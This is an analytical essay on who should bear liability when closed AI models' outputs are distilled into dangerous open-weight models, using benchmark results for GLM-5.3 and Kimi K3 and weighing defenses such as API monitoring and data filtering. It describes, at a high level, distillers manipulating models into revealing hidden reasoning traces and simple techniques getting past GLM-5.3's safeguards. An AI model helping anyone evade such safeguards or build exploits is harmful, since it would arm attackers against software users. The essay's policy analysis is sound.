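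Joint liability can make the other parties cover the share of a distiller who can't be found. In a hypothetical case with a $100 million loss, a court assigns 80% of the fault to an anonymous distiller, 10% to a careless open developer and 10% to a careless API provider. If each is liable only for its own share, the victim recovers $20 million and bears the other $80 million. Under full joint liability, the victim recovers everything, and the developer and the provider pay $50 million each, five times their assigned shares.

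That looks harsh, but American law gives it some support when the missing wrongdoer is exactly the person the defendant should have guarded against. The American Law Institute's later *Restatement* on apportioning liability (2000) recommends that someone who failed to protect another person from a specific risk of intentional wrongdoing should cover the wrongdoer's share as well as their own. Otherwise, a more vicious intruder would bear a larger share of the blame, and the careless guard would owe less.

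If the open developer is also out of reach, the API's provider pays the full $100 million. This would often happen today, because many of the most capable open-weight models come from China while the leading closed developers are American. The open developer can be the one left paying if someone distils a Chinese open-weight teacher into an American open model. A rule that nominally charges everyone therefore ends up charging whichever careless company an American court can reach, largely regardless of how much danger that company added.

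Joint liability also works better for a cyberattack on a hospital than for a pandemic. No AI company could pay for a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, and if harming thousands of people would already bankrupt a company, liability gives it no extra reason to avoid harming millions. For harms of that size, requiring precautions matters much more than letting victims sue afterwards.

An anonymous distiller also creates a problem of evidence. An investigator who obtains the distilled weights can often identify the base model from its architecture and from how closely its parameters match a public release, but the closed model used as the teacher leaves no comparably reliable mark. The open developer may therefore be easier to sue, even when most of the added skill came from the closed model. It would then need evidence of the closed model's contribution to recover anything from the closed provider.

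## How much of the danger comes from the closed model

An open developer that wants a closed developer to share the cost of a harm has to show how much the closed model added. Researchers usually start with the share of the gap recovered. They give the base model, the teacher and the distilled model the same test and calculate

$$R = \frac{D - B}{T - B}$$

where $B$, $T$ and $D$ are the scores of the base model, the teacher and the distilled model. $R$ is 0 if the training achieved nothing and 1 if the distilled model does as well as its teacher.

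Suppose the base model scores 40 on a test of some hazardous skill, the teacher scores 90 and the distilled model scores 60. Distillation closed 20 points of a 50-point gap, so $R$ is 40%. Suppose also that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 55. Training on the teacher's outputs then made the model dangerous, but the base model already had 40 of the distilled model's 60 points, or two thirds. Both statements are correct, so each developer can cite the one that makes the other look worse.

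In Kaunismaa and colleagues' chemistry experiments, where $R$ was also about 40%, training on textbooks or on the open model's own outputs helped little. The textbook comparison matters as much as the 40% because it suggests that the most obvious substitutes for a closed teacher would not have worked nearly as well.

### What the ratio measures

$R$ measures how much skill passed from one model to another, and it is a poor guide to responsibility. It depends on how good the teacher is. If the teacher had scored 65 instead of 90, the same distilled model would have recovered 80% of the gap but been just as dangerous. $R$ also doesn't account for where the danger line falls. A base model that rises from 54 to 56 crosses the line after recovering less than 6% of the gap to a teacher at 90, while one that rises from 10 to 42 recovers 40% and is still well below the line.

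The Shapley value doesn't use $R$. Suppose there is no harm below the line, and the dangerous model can exist only if both the release and the API are available. Neither developer adds any harm alone, so the Shapley value assigns each of them half of the total, whether the training added 20 points or 2.

$D - B$ also includes everything that happened to the model between the two tests, which may be much more than distillation. In April 2026 the White House argued that models built by unauthorized distillation don't match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026) disputed this in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, using ten hacking scenarios based on real vulnerabilities. The details weren't public, so no model could have memorized the answers. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 did better than Claude Opus 4.6, the model Z.ai had allegedly distilled it from, but worse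 than newer American models.

If the allegation is true, $R$ was over 100% on that test. The excess must have come from something else, such as other training or careful selection of the teacher's best answers. A high $R$ can therefore result from the distiller's skill just as easily as from how much the teacher's answers reveal.

### What the American agencies claim

Outside the laboratory, the NSA, CISA and FBI make the largest claim about closed models' contribution in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), their September advisory. The agencies call distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. They write that the companies have taken billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since late 2024, and that this made development much faster and cheaper. They infer the importance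 of distillation from the size and sophistication of the campaigns. They don't estimate the speedup or savings, and they report no test of what the Chinese models could do without the American outputs.

The number of exchanges with a closed model seems to be a bad way to estimate the effect of distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba between May and July, and over 23 million to Moonshot in the same months. It attributes only about 3.4 million to Z.ai, over 17 days, yet Z.ai's next model was much better at building cyberattacks than Moonshot's. The counts cover different periods and leave out exchanges with other American models, so they can't be used to rank the companies by how much they distilled.

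The agencies also seem to have got some dates wrong. Their list of models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 includes Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Both came out after mid-2025, and DeepSeek released R1 early that year. This doesn't disprove the rest of the advisory, but it makes the list an unreliable guide to which teacher improved which model.

### Government tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

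The agencies' one specific claim about a recent model is that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. A Moonshot employee had already mocked that idea in July because the two models launched so close together. Government tests show how capable Kimi K3 is, but they can't show whether it was trained on Claude Fable 5's data.

The tests used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the model tries to write exploits, meaning code that turns a flaw into an attack. The score depends on how powerful the exploits are.

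The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had used the same benchmark on GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports a score of 21.4%, compared with 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at the time, roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 from four months earlier. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused during ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step.

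*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The most severe outcome on the benchmark is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker hijack the target. The best models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. The two institutes also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts.

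So if Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on Fable 5's outputs, the training did not give it the strongest American models' hacking skills. That counts against the idea that distillation copies everything a frontier model can do. The outputs may still have contributed a lot, but $R$ can't be calculated without $B$, and nobody outside Moonshot can test Kimi K3 as it was before any training on those outputs. GLM-5.2's score can't substitute for $B$ because a different company built GLM-5.2 from a different base.

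$T$ also has a problem. The institutes tested the American models with the developers' outer safeguards switched off, to see everything the models could do. A distiller normally has to buy outputs with those safeguards on, and may therefore be unable to close the whole gap between Kimi K3 and the best American models through an API.

How quickly open models catch up is another indirect clue. The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Successful distillation would shorten the gap, but so would faster releases of open models. AISI counts from each model's release date, and American companies often spend months testing a finished model before releasing it.

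### Two accounts of GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is better evidence, because Z.ai built it by training GLM-5.2 further and outsiders can test both. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) dates the announcement, titled "GLM-5.3: Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities", to August 14, two months after GLM-5.2.

Z.ai wrote that "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3." It used more computing power and a larger, more varied set of environments, which are simulated workspaces where a model earns rewards for completing tasks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model's skill at exploiting vulnerabilities grew well beyond what its designers had intended.

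KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reproduces Z.ai's own results, in which the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 on ExploitBench and from 77.2 to 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities. The CyberGym score is slightly ahead of the leading American models, but it is less alarming than the ExploitBench score because finding a crash is only an early step toward an attack. The paper that introduced CyberGym reports 759 crashes, which led to nine confirmed new vulnerabilities after people checked them.

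These scores are enough to calculate $R$ if we assume, unrealistically, that the whole improvement came from distillation. Since Z.ai hasn't named a teacher, the table uses two. One is GPT-5.5, which the agencies allege Z.ai had distilled by the middle of the year. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, is only an example of a leading closed model.

| Test | Supposed teacher | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Teacher | Share of gap recovered |
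|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.6 | 114% |
| ExploitBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.4 | 54.4 | 76.5 | 58% |
| ExploitBench | GPT-5.5 | 24.4 | 54.4 | 40.7 | 184% |

The GPT-5.5 score comes from CAISI and the rest from Z.ai, so the last row mixes two test setups, but the spread is too wide for that to explain it. Someone could quote 58% to call GLM-5.3 a partial copy, or quote 184% to credit Z.ai's engineers and point out that GPT-5.5 had no such skill to copy.

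Anthropic says Z.ai tried to distill American models' hacking skills shortly before the release. It says Z.ai first tried Fable 5, gave up because the safeguards degraded the results, and moved to models whose safeguards it judged weaker. According to Anthropic, the main target was the best model from another American company, which Anthropic doesn't name, and Z.ai used Claude Opus 4.6 mostly to grade that model's answers.

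This is compatible with Z.ai's account. Distillation is a form of post-training, so a company that says it did only post-training hasn't denied distilling. Z.ai has also said that it used AI agents to build many of the environments and to grade the model's attempts. It hasn't disclosed GLM-5.3's training data. American models could have been used at any of these points, to write solutions or to grade attempts, and each use would count as distillation in the loose sense.

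Anthropic's report describes what Z.ai did with Claude but gives little evidence of what Z.ai gained. It doesn't estimate how GLM-5.3 would have scored without American outputs. It does mention internal research in which distilled models became more capable in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges had little to do with those subjects, but it gives no figures for that research, and Anthropic competes with Z.ai. Anthropic also says that several Chinese companies obtained some of Claude's reasoning traces, though Sokhansanj had found no evidence of complete traces. If Anthropic is right, those companies had better training material than ordinary answers.

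### Lambert's estimate

Nathan Lambert extended his doubts about distillation to GLM-5.3 on the day it was announced. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), he doesn't consider distillation "the major factor" in how Chinese companies keep up. He gives no number, so his claim could mean anything from a negligible share to nearly half.

His most relevant argument is that Z.ai's description fits a model shaped mainly by reinforcement learning. A company can't distil the environments, the systems to run them at scale, or the methods for combining them. It has to build or buy them, and he has heard that American data companies are selling a growing number of environments to Chinese developers. He also thinks Z.ai is very good at this work, having trained language models for longer than almost anyone.

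The rest of his explanation is about why Chinese models look so close to American ones. Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months and have much better models in-house. Z.ai also pays slightly more attention to public benchmarks, and it can concentrate on fewer uses. All of this may be true, but only the argument about reinforcement learning explains how GLM-5.2 gained 30 points on ExploitBench in two months.

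Lambert wrote before Anthropic published its allegations about GLM-5.3, which concern the part of the training that he thought distillation couldn't contribute to. A teacher model can't supply the machinery for reinforcement learning, but it can solve practice problems and grade attempts. Lambert's view that Z.ai did most of the work itself still seems more likely. But that leaves open whether GLM-5.3 would have become dangerous without the American models, because even a minor contribution can make a model dangerous if it was already close.

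### After the weights came out

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 without releasing its weights. It gave selected security partners access first and said it would spend two weeks testing the model and strengthening its safeguards. On August 28 it posted the weights on Hugging Face, under a more restrictive license than GLM-5.2's. Even a compressed version needs 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary home computer has.

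The extra two weeks did little to limit misuse. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude. They concluded that the model could build complete exploits without human help, and that its release significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though defenders could use it too.

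Other testers, who have no stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and Z.ai, broadly agree about the model's ability. Fasano and colleagues report that on September 17 CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. In October the security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result so far for an open model. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on October 30 which found that the model's ability to develop attack code had more than doubled since GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

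The improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 is therefore well established, and anyone with enough hardware can now use the newer model. But these groups all tested the finished model, so they couldn't separate the effect of Z.ai's extra computing power and environments from the effect of American models' outputs. The same is true of Kimi K3.

### The missing experiment

To measure how much of the danger comes from the closed model, researchers could train three copies of one base model with the same computing budget and the same amount of data. The first copy would learn from a closed model's outputs and the second from those of the best open-weight model. The third would have no teacher model and would learn from material written by people and from practice with automatic scoring. The researchers would then compare all three against a danger threshold fixed beforehand.

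If $D_c$, $D_o$ and $D_n$ are the scores after training with the closed teacher, the open teacher and no teacher, the total improvement splits into

$$D_c - B = (D_n - B) + (D_o - D_n) + (D_c - D_o)$$

The first bracket is the effect of extra training alone, and the second is what an open teacher adds. Only the last bracket depends on access to a closed model. It is what the closed model adds for a distiller who would otherwise use an open teacher, and many distillers could use one.

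In the invented case from the start of the section, the base model scored 40, the closed teacher 90 and the distilled model 60, with danger beginning at 55. Each row below is consistent with those numbers, and $R$ is 40% in every row.

| What gets the model past 55 | No teacher | Open teacher | Closed teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the closed teacher | 42 | 47 | 60 |
| Either teacher | 42 | 58 | 60 |
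| Extra training alone | 57 | 58 | 60 |

If only the closed teacher is enough to produce a dangerous model, the case for attributing the risk to the API is strong, because a distiller without access to it would have ended up with a harmless model. If either teacher is enough, shutting the API would barely slow the distiller down. If extra training is enough, anyone with the weights and a computing budget could already have produced the dangerous model, so the open developer's test before release should have caught the danger. Lambert's account of GLM-5.3 is closest to this last possibility, and Anthropic's to the first.

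The open teacher is the hardest part of the experiment to get right, because many open-weight models, including Lambert's Olmo models, have themselves learned from closed ones. Closed models would therefore still have some influence on the comparison. The experiment would show whether a distiller can do without the API today, but not where the skill originally came from.

The researchers would also have to continue training through the reinforcement learning that normally follows. A copy that starts with good answers from a teacher may be far ahead at first, then lose most of its lead as the other copies go through reinforcement learning. Stopping early would therefore exaggerate the teacher's contribution to a model like GLM-5.3. But it would be the realistic choice for a hobbyist who only trains a finished model on a few thousand answers.

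The threshold needs to be chosen carefully because an average score can hide whether a model has the capabilities that matter. Kimi K3 scored eight points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench but never achieved arbitrary code execution. A threshold based on reaching that stage would be more useful to a government than one set at 40% or 50% of the total score. Applying the threshold would also require several training runs of each kind, since a single lucky run could cause a copy to be misclassified.

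All this would be expensive with a model as large as GLM-5.2, which has about 750 billion parameters, and results from a small model might not apply to a larger one. Closed developers are in the best position to try. Anthropic already fine-tuned base models on Claude's transcripts for its August risk report. It could train matching copies, some with an open teacher and some with no teacher, and ask CAISI or the UK institute to test all the models.

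One experiment wouldn't answer the question for every pair of models. OpenAI tried and failed to improve gpt-oss's hacking using solutions from a precursor to o3, but the attempt might have succeeded with a much stronger teacher. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the comparison as closed models improve.

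## Which side can prevent it at lower cost

Nobody has yet run the experiment that would measure how much danger a closed model adds, but assigning a duty to prevent that danger doesn't require the result. Economists and lawyers have a test that compares what each party would have to give up to prevent the harm, regardless of how much each contributed to it.

### Coase's confectioner and Calabresi's rule

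*The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), by the economist Ronald Coase, laid the groundwork for comparing the two sides' costs. One of his examples was an 1879 English lawsuit. A London confectioner had run noisy machinery for decades before the doctor next door built a consulting room against the confectioner's kitchen wall. The doctor sued over the noise and won. Coase objected to treating the confectioner as the only cause, because the noise would have bothered nobody without the consulting room. Stopping the machinery would also harm the confectioner. Coase called such harms reciprocal and thought the choice was which of the two losses to avoid.

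An open-weight release and a closed model's API are each fairly harmless without the other, and restricting either one takes something valuable from honest users. Which came first matters no more than it did in Coase's disputes between neighbors.

Coase also argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the neighbors would reach the same sensible arrangement whoever won the lawsuit, because the one with more to lose would pay the other to give way. The choice of rule matters for distillation because an open developer can't negotiate with the makers of closed models that don't exist yet, or with future victims nobody can identify.

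In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. It should therefore place the cost of an accident on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply, the least-cost avoider.

Unlike the Shapley value, this rule takes the cost of prevention into account, so it can assign a duty when causal shares can't. Suppose that in the invented example the closed developer could prevent the extra 10 units of harm with precautions that cost 1, while the open developer could prevent it only by giving up a release worth 6 to the public. Calabresi's rule would then assign the duty to the closed developer. If the costs were reversed, the open developer would have it. The cost of a precaution includes whatever honest users lose, which for AI models is often much more than the developer spends.

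### When both sides have to take care

The rule is easiest to apply when either party could prevent all the harm alone, but precautions against distillation are usually only partly effective. Suppose the extra harm is 10 units without precautions. Precautions at the API cost 1 unit and reduce the harm to 4, precautions before the release cost 1.5 and reduce it to 5, and both together reduce it to 2.

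| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Harm that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Closed developer | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Open developer | 1.5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Both | 2.5 | 2 | 4.5 |

The total cost of precautions and remaining harm is lowest when both developers act. But the open developer's precautions prevent 5 units of harm if the API is unprotected and only 2 if it is protected. If those precautions cost 3 units instead of 1.5, they would be worthwhile only if the closed developer had not acted. So the right duty for one side depends on how well the other side prevents harm.

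Charging the closed developer for all the remaining harm would give the open developer no reason to spend its 1.5. John Prather Brown's *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability* (1973) showed that a negligence rule can make both parties to an accident careful if courts set the standard of care correctly. Brown's parties were an injurer and a victim. With two developers and an outside victim, each developer needs its own standard, and courts need some idea of how much the available precautions reduce harm to set those standards.

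### Watching accounts and traffic

A closed developer can look for distillers in its API traffic. According to CNAS, it can see what customers ask, who they are, where they connect from and how their behavior changes over time. Tracking behavior over time matters because single requests often look innocent. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. Any office might send that prompt, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest distillation.

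OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, posted on September 30, describes a campaign to extract the reasoning traces that the company hides from customers. The operators manipulated OpenAI's models into revealing the traces, without breaking its encryption or getting into its databases. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI first saw low-level activity on July 1. On July 24 and 25, it found 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fit the same pattern. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the operation. The company banned the accounts, tightened its sign-up controls, expanded its network monitoring and fixed the flaw that the operators had used.

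OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but it gave no technical evidence and told Johnson it was withholding further information for security reasons. The attribution matters for blame, but the timing is more useful for judging the cost of prevention. OpenAI took four weeks to end the campaign. That is short compared with the years that released weights stay in circulation, but long enough to collect several thousand answers. The users in late July averaged only four prompts each, so OpenAI could hardly have recognized the campaign by examining accounts one at a time.

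By November OpenAI was banning thousands of accounts a week, and in some weeks tens of thousands, according to 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). When it identifies one account in a coordinated network, it removes the whole network. Honest customers can lose their accounts if OpenAI wrongly links them to a distiller, and the number of bans doesn't show how often that happens. Detection also requires the company to analyze its customers' conversations for patterns, which many businesses dislike. Cloud companies promise not to share those conversations partly because privacy helps them sell the service.

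### Withholding the reasoning

Closed developers can also make each answer less useful for training by showing a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full trace. In an Anthropic test reported in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a model trained on the full reasoning traces of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. A model trained on summaries of the traces scored 71.8%.

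The summaries were clearly worse teaching material, but 71.8% is still a high score. The two scores aren't enough to work out how much of the benefit of distillation was lost, because that also depends on the model's score before either kind of training. The summaries removed most of the benefit if the model started at 70%, but only about a fifth if it started at 40%.

In the study behind OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 20), models trained on exact traces also did better on cybersecurity tasks than models trained on summaries. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) notes that the advantage remained after a small amount of reinforcement learning. A well-funded distiller would do much more. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) found that some defenses that look effective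 immediately after distillation fail once the distilled model is trained further.

OpenAI has become much better at hiding its models' reasoning traces. In its internal tests, attempts to extract them succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). The attackers were six AI models, and real distillers may try methods that those six didn't.

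Withholding reasoning traces to prevent distillation also harms honest users. O'Shei, a software developer, argues that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise AI agents. Strange reasoning is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, so someone who can't read it may discover the problem only after the agent has deleted something. A summary may be enough for most people, but it is a poor substitute when an engineer needs to find exactly where an agent went wrong. Withholding the traces therefore reduces the risk from distillation but makes agents harder to use safely.

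### Anthropic's October figures

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), posted on October 12, reports early evidence suggesting that the company's new methods cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, quotes a more exact description of what was cut, "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", which fell by a factor of 10 to 100.

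Anthropic measured how much hidden reasoning distillers extracted from Claude. It did not measure how many ordinary answers they collected or how capable their models became, and it can count only the extraction it recognizes. The post's opening summary refers to a reduction in "the rate of distillation", which is a broader claim than this measurement supports.

A large percentage cut can still leave a lot of data. Anthropic had attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. If a 99% cut applied to exchanges, which it may not, about 1.5 million would remain, far more than the roughly 10,000 transcripts in Anthropic's definition of a successful attack. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a distilled model's capability depends partly on how many outputs the distiller obtains and how much computing power is available for training. Cutting the supply of reasoning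 should therefore slow a large company, but it may not affect a distiller who needs only a few thousand good examples.

Anthropic's classifiers for blocking attempts to extract reasoning wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. This rarely affects a typical customer, but honest customers could still make up most of the people blocked. If a service received 10 million requests, 1,000 of them extraction attempts, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would block about 10,000 legitimate requests, ten times the number of attacks. These figures are only illustrative, because Anthropic's actual rate is lower by an unstated amount and the share of requests that are attacks isn't public.

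On September 24, Anthropic resumed charging for requests that these classifiers block, to make repeated attempts expensive. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out that a legitimate customer can therefore pay for a request and get no answer. Some developers also had to update their software because Anthropic restricted how they could edit a conversation's history. These are nuisances, but small compared with losing access to a useful model.

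The classifiers' false-positive rate is low because few honest customers have any reason to ask for reasoning that Anthropic has hidden. The company can block those requests without turning away many honest customers, but it can't do the same with ordinary chemistry questions. Kaunismaa and colleagues trained their models on permitted answers, and a safeguard against extracting hidden reasoning wouldn't stop that. Anthropic's figures are therefore strong evidence about defending against industrial campaigns that want reasoning traces, but very weak evidence about the amateur in the plain case, who may only need good answers.

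### Vetting customers

Against amateurs, a closed developer could verify customers' identities before giving them detailed help with the most hazardous subjects. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggested this for advanced science. A university laboratory or a drug company could register once and then work normally. Anyone who wanted several thousand detailed answers about toxic compounds would have to give a name and a reason, so the developer would know whom to watch.

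Vetting is easy when most people with legitimate reasons to ask about a subject work for organizations that can vouch for them, and much harder when they don't. A student in a country with unreliable records, or an independent security researcher, may have an excellent reason to ask but no way to prove it. Vetting is also less effective against distillation than against direct misuse, because a model can learn a dangerous skill from harmless answers. To prevent that completely, the developer would have to vet people who ask about ordinary chemistry, which few would think worthwhile.

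### Testing and filtering before release

Distillation creates a problem for release-side measures that ordinary misuse doesn't, because a distiller can supply exactly what the open developer left out. The testing duty at least accounts for this, since it covers training on the answers of current teacher models. Its main burdens on the developer are running the test and occasionally having to keep a useful model private.

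The safety margin is harder to set, because teacher models and training methods can improve quickly. Suppose a regulator had set the danger line at 50% on ExploitBench, the hacking benchmark, and required a margin of 20 points. GLM-5.2 would have passed with a score of 24.4%, but its successor reached 54.4% after two more months of training. Z.ai had far more computing power and expertise than most outsiders, and much of the improvement probably didn't come from distillation. Still, a margin large enough to allow for a gain of that size would have ruled out GLM-5.2 and many models like it.

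An open developer can also remove hazardous material before pre-training. The best-known result is from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data without text about biological threats. The models resisted 300 million tokens of further training on such text, more than ten times what defenses added after pre-training could withstand, and showed no loss of unrelated skills. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* adds that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, although it discarded many harmless documents.

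At perhaps 1,000 tokens per answer, the 5,000 answers that Kaunismaa and colleagues used would come to only 5 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models with documents, so their results don't show that a filtered model could resist these answers. In the chemistry experiments, textbooks, which are similar to those documents, taught far less than a strong teacher's answers. Training a filtered model on a closed model's answers about the subject that its developer removed would test whether filtering survives distillation, and should be fairly cheap for a model of this size.

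*Open Technical Problems* concludes that filtering out an entire field of science can give lasting protection, but filtering out a narrow scientific topic or bad behavior doesn't. This makes sense because a model that knows the surrounding field can learn a missing topic from relatively few examples. OpenAI tried filtering with gpt-oss, but it was ineffective. A developer may not find out that a filter failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start over.

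### Tamper resistance and staged release

Some researchers instead train a model to make its harmful skills harder to bring out through later fine-tuning. This is mainly meant to stop a distiller from recovering knowledge already in the model. Stopping a distiller from adding new knowledge is harder, because the model would have to learn one subject badly, even from a teacher model's clear explanations, and still learn everything else well.

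Protecting open weights against retraining would also frustrate honest users. People download open weights largely because they can retrain them, and fine-tuning a model on a chemical company's own safety records looks much like training it on a closed model's outputs. A developer could interfere less with honest users by protecting only a few hazardous subjects, but such narrow protection is probably the easiest kind to train away.

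Staged release gives outsiders limited access first and the weights later. The developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans before releasing the weights, as Z.ai did during its two-week delay of GLM-5.3. The delay no longer protects anyone once the weights are out, so its value depends on what people do with the time. Software companies can use a strong hacking model to find and fix their own flaws before attackers have it, so even a few months could help. In biology, Amodei says, building a defense can take years, and no open developer will wait that long.

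A delay also postpones every legitimate use that needs the weights, such as safety research on the model's inner workings or a hospital running the model on its own machines. But unlike filtering, a delay doesn't make the released model worse.

### The two sides compared

| | Closed developer | Open developer |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on industrial campaigns | Large cut in hidden reasoning extracted, at Anthropic | Little, if the distiller has its own base model |
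| Effect on a small distiller | Uncertain, because permitted answers can be enough | Uncertain, though filtering may help in some sciences |
| Main cost to honest users | Wrongful blocks and bans, monitoring, less visible reasoning | Missing knowledge, delays, models that never appear |
| Correcting a mistake | Possible within days or weeks, for future sales | Possible only before release |
| Dependence on rivals | High, because other providers sell similar answers | High, because other open models can replace a filtered one |
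| Reach over distillers abroad | They have to buy from a provider or its resellers | None after release, and no control over foreign releases |

The effect of either side's precautions depends heavily on its competitors. Anthropic says that Z.ai gave up on Fable 5 and moved to models with weaker safeguards, so Anthropic's precautions partly shifted the problem to those models. An open developer that filters out hazardous biology likewise achieves little if the distiller can download a comparable unfiltered model.

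The closed side can coordinate more easily because there are only a handful of frontier providers, while open developers are more numerous and many of the leading ones are in China. OpenAI shared what it learned from the July campaign with the Frontier Model Forum, and said that other companies' models had the same vulnerability. But this advantage is limited. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory describes campaigns that deliberately spread across several providers, so that each sees only part of the activity. CNAS adds that legal and privacy rules limit how much live information the companies can exchange, and cloud companies and other resellers also have to cooperate.

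Their incentives are also mixed. CNAS thinks leading developers have every reason to stop distillation, but Anthropic is less sure. Anthropic reports that it turned away paying distillers whose requests amounted to trillions of tokens, giving up what it called meaningful revenue, and thinks the industry's incentives often favor doing nothing. Both views can be right, because the company with the best model loses most from being copied, while one with a slightly weaker model may be willing to accept the business its rival refused.

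The closed developer is the least-cost avoider for distillation of hidden reasoning and for industrial campaigns. It can reduce the supply of outputs to distill with little burden on honest customers, and the distiller may be an open developer in another country. But if an open model already has a dangerous skill hidden behind refusals, its developer can prevent the harm at much lower cost by finding the skill before release. A duty on the open developer is also the only useful one when an open-weight teacher would work as well as a closed one.

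### When neither precaution is enough alone

The earlier table assumed that each side's precautions do some good even if the other side does nothing. With distillation, this may be false. Let $n^*$ be the number of answers that would make a base model dangerous, and $n_{\max}$ the number that a distiller can collect before the provider stops him. Prevention succeeds only if

$$n_{\max} < n^*$$

Closed developers can lower $n_{\max}$, the number of answers a distiller can collect, by detecting distillers sooner. Open developers can raise $n^*$, the number a distiller needs, by filtering. Suppose $n_{\max}$ is 20,000 and $n^*$ is 5,000. If better detection lowers $n_{\max}$ to 10,000 and filtering raises $n^*$ to 15,000, the distiller can't collect enough answers, but either precaution alone would fail. A court that considered each precaution separately would find both useless and excuse both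 developers.

A modest release-side measure could be worth requiring even though a determined distiller can overcome it, because it only has to make the distiller collect enough data for someone to notice. Real answers vary in quality, so no single number will mark that point.

### Biology and hacking

Which precautions sacrifice the least usefulness depends on the subject. Removing dangerous biology from a model's training data would inconvenience some scientists, but the model could still write software or summarize contracts well. In hacking, the dangerous skill is almost the same as the useful one, because fixing a security flaw requires much of the knowledge needed to exploit it. An open developer that removed everything relevant would have a model that is bad at programming.

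Closed developers have a similar problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* acknowledges that no system can completely prevent misuse in cybersecurity without severely harming defensive uses. Anthropic's August tests suggest, though, that closed developers' defenses against distillation work better in hacking than in biology. Those tests came before the October measures, so the difference may not last.

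If the open developer's filtering holds up against distillation, it looks like the better first defense for biology, with vetting at the API for the most detailed help. For hacking, the API's controls look better, combined with a staged release that gives defenders time to fix their software. This is a reasonable starting point for assigning duties, but it rests on few experiments, and no one has yet run the important one for biology, which is distilling into a filtered model.

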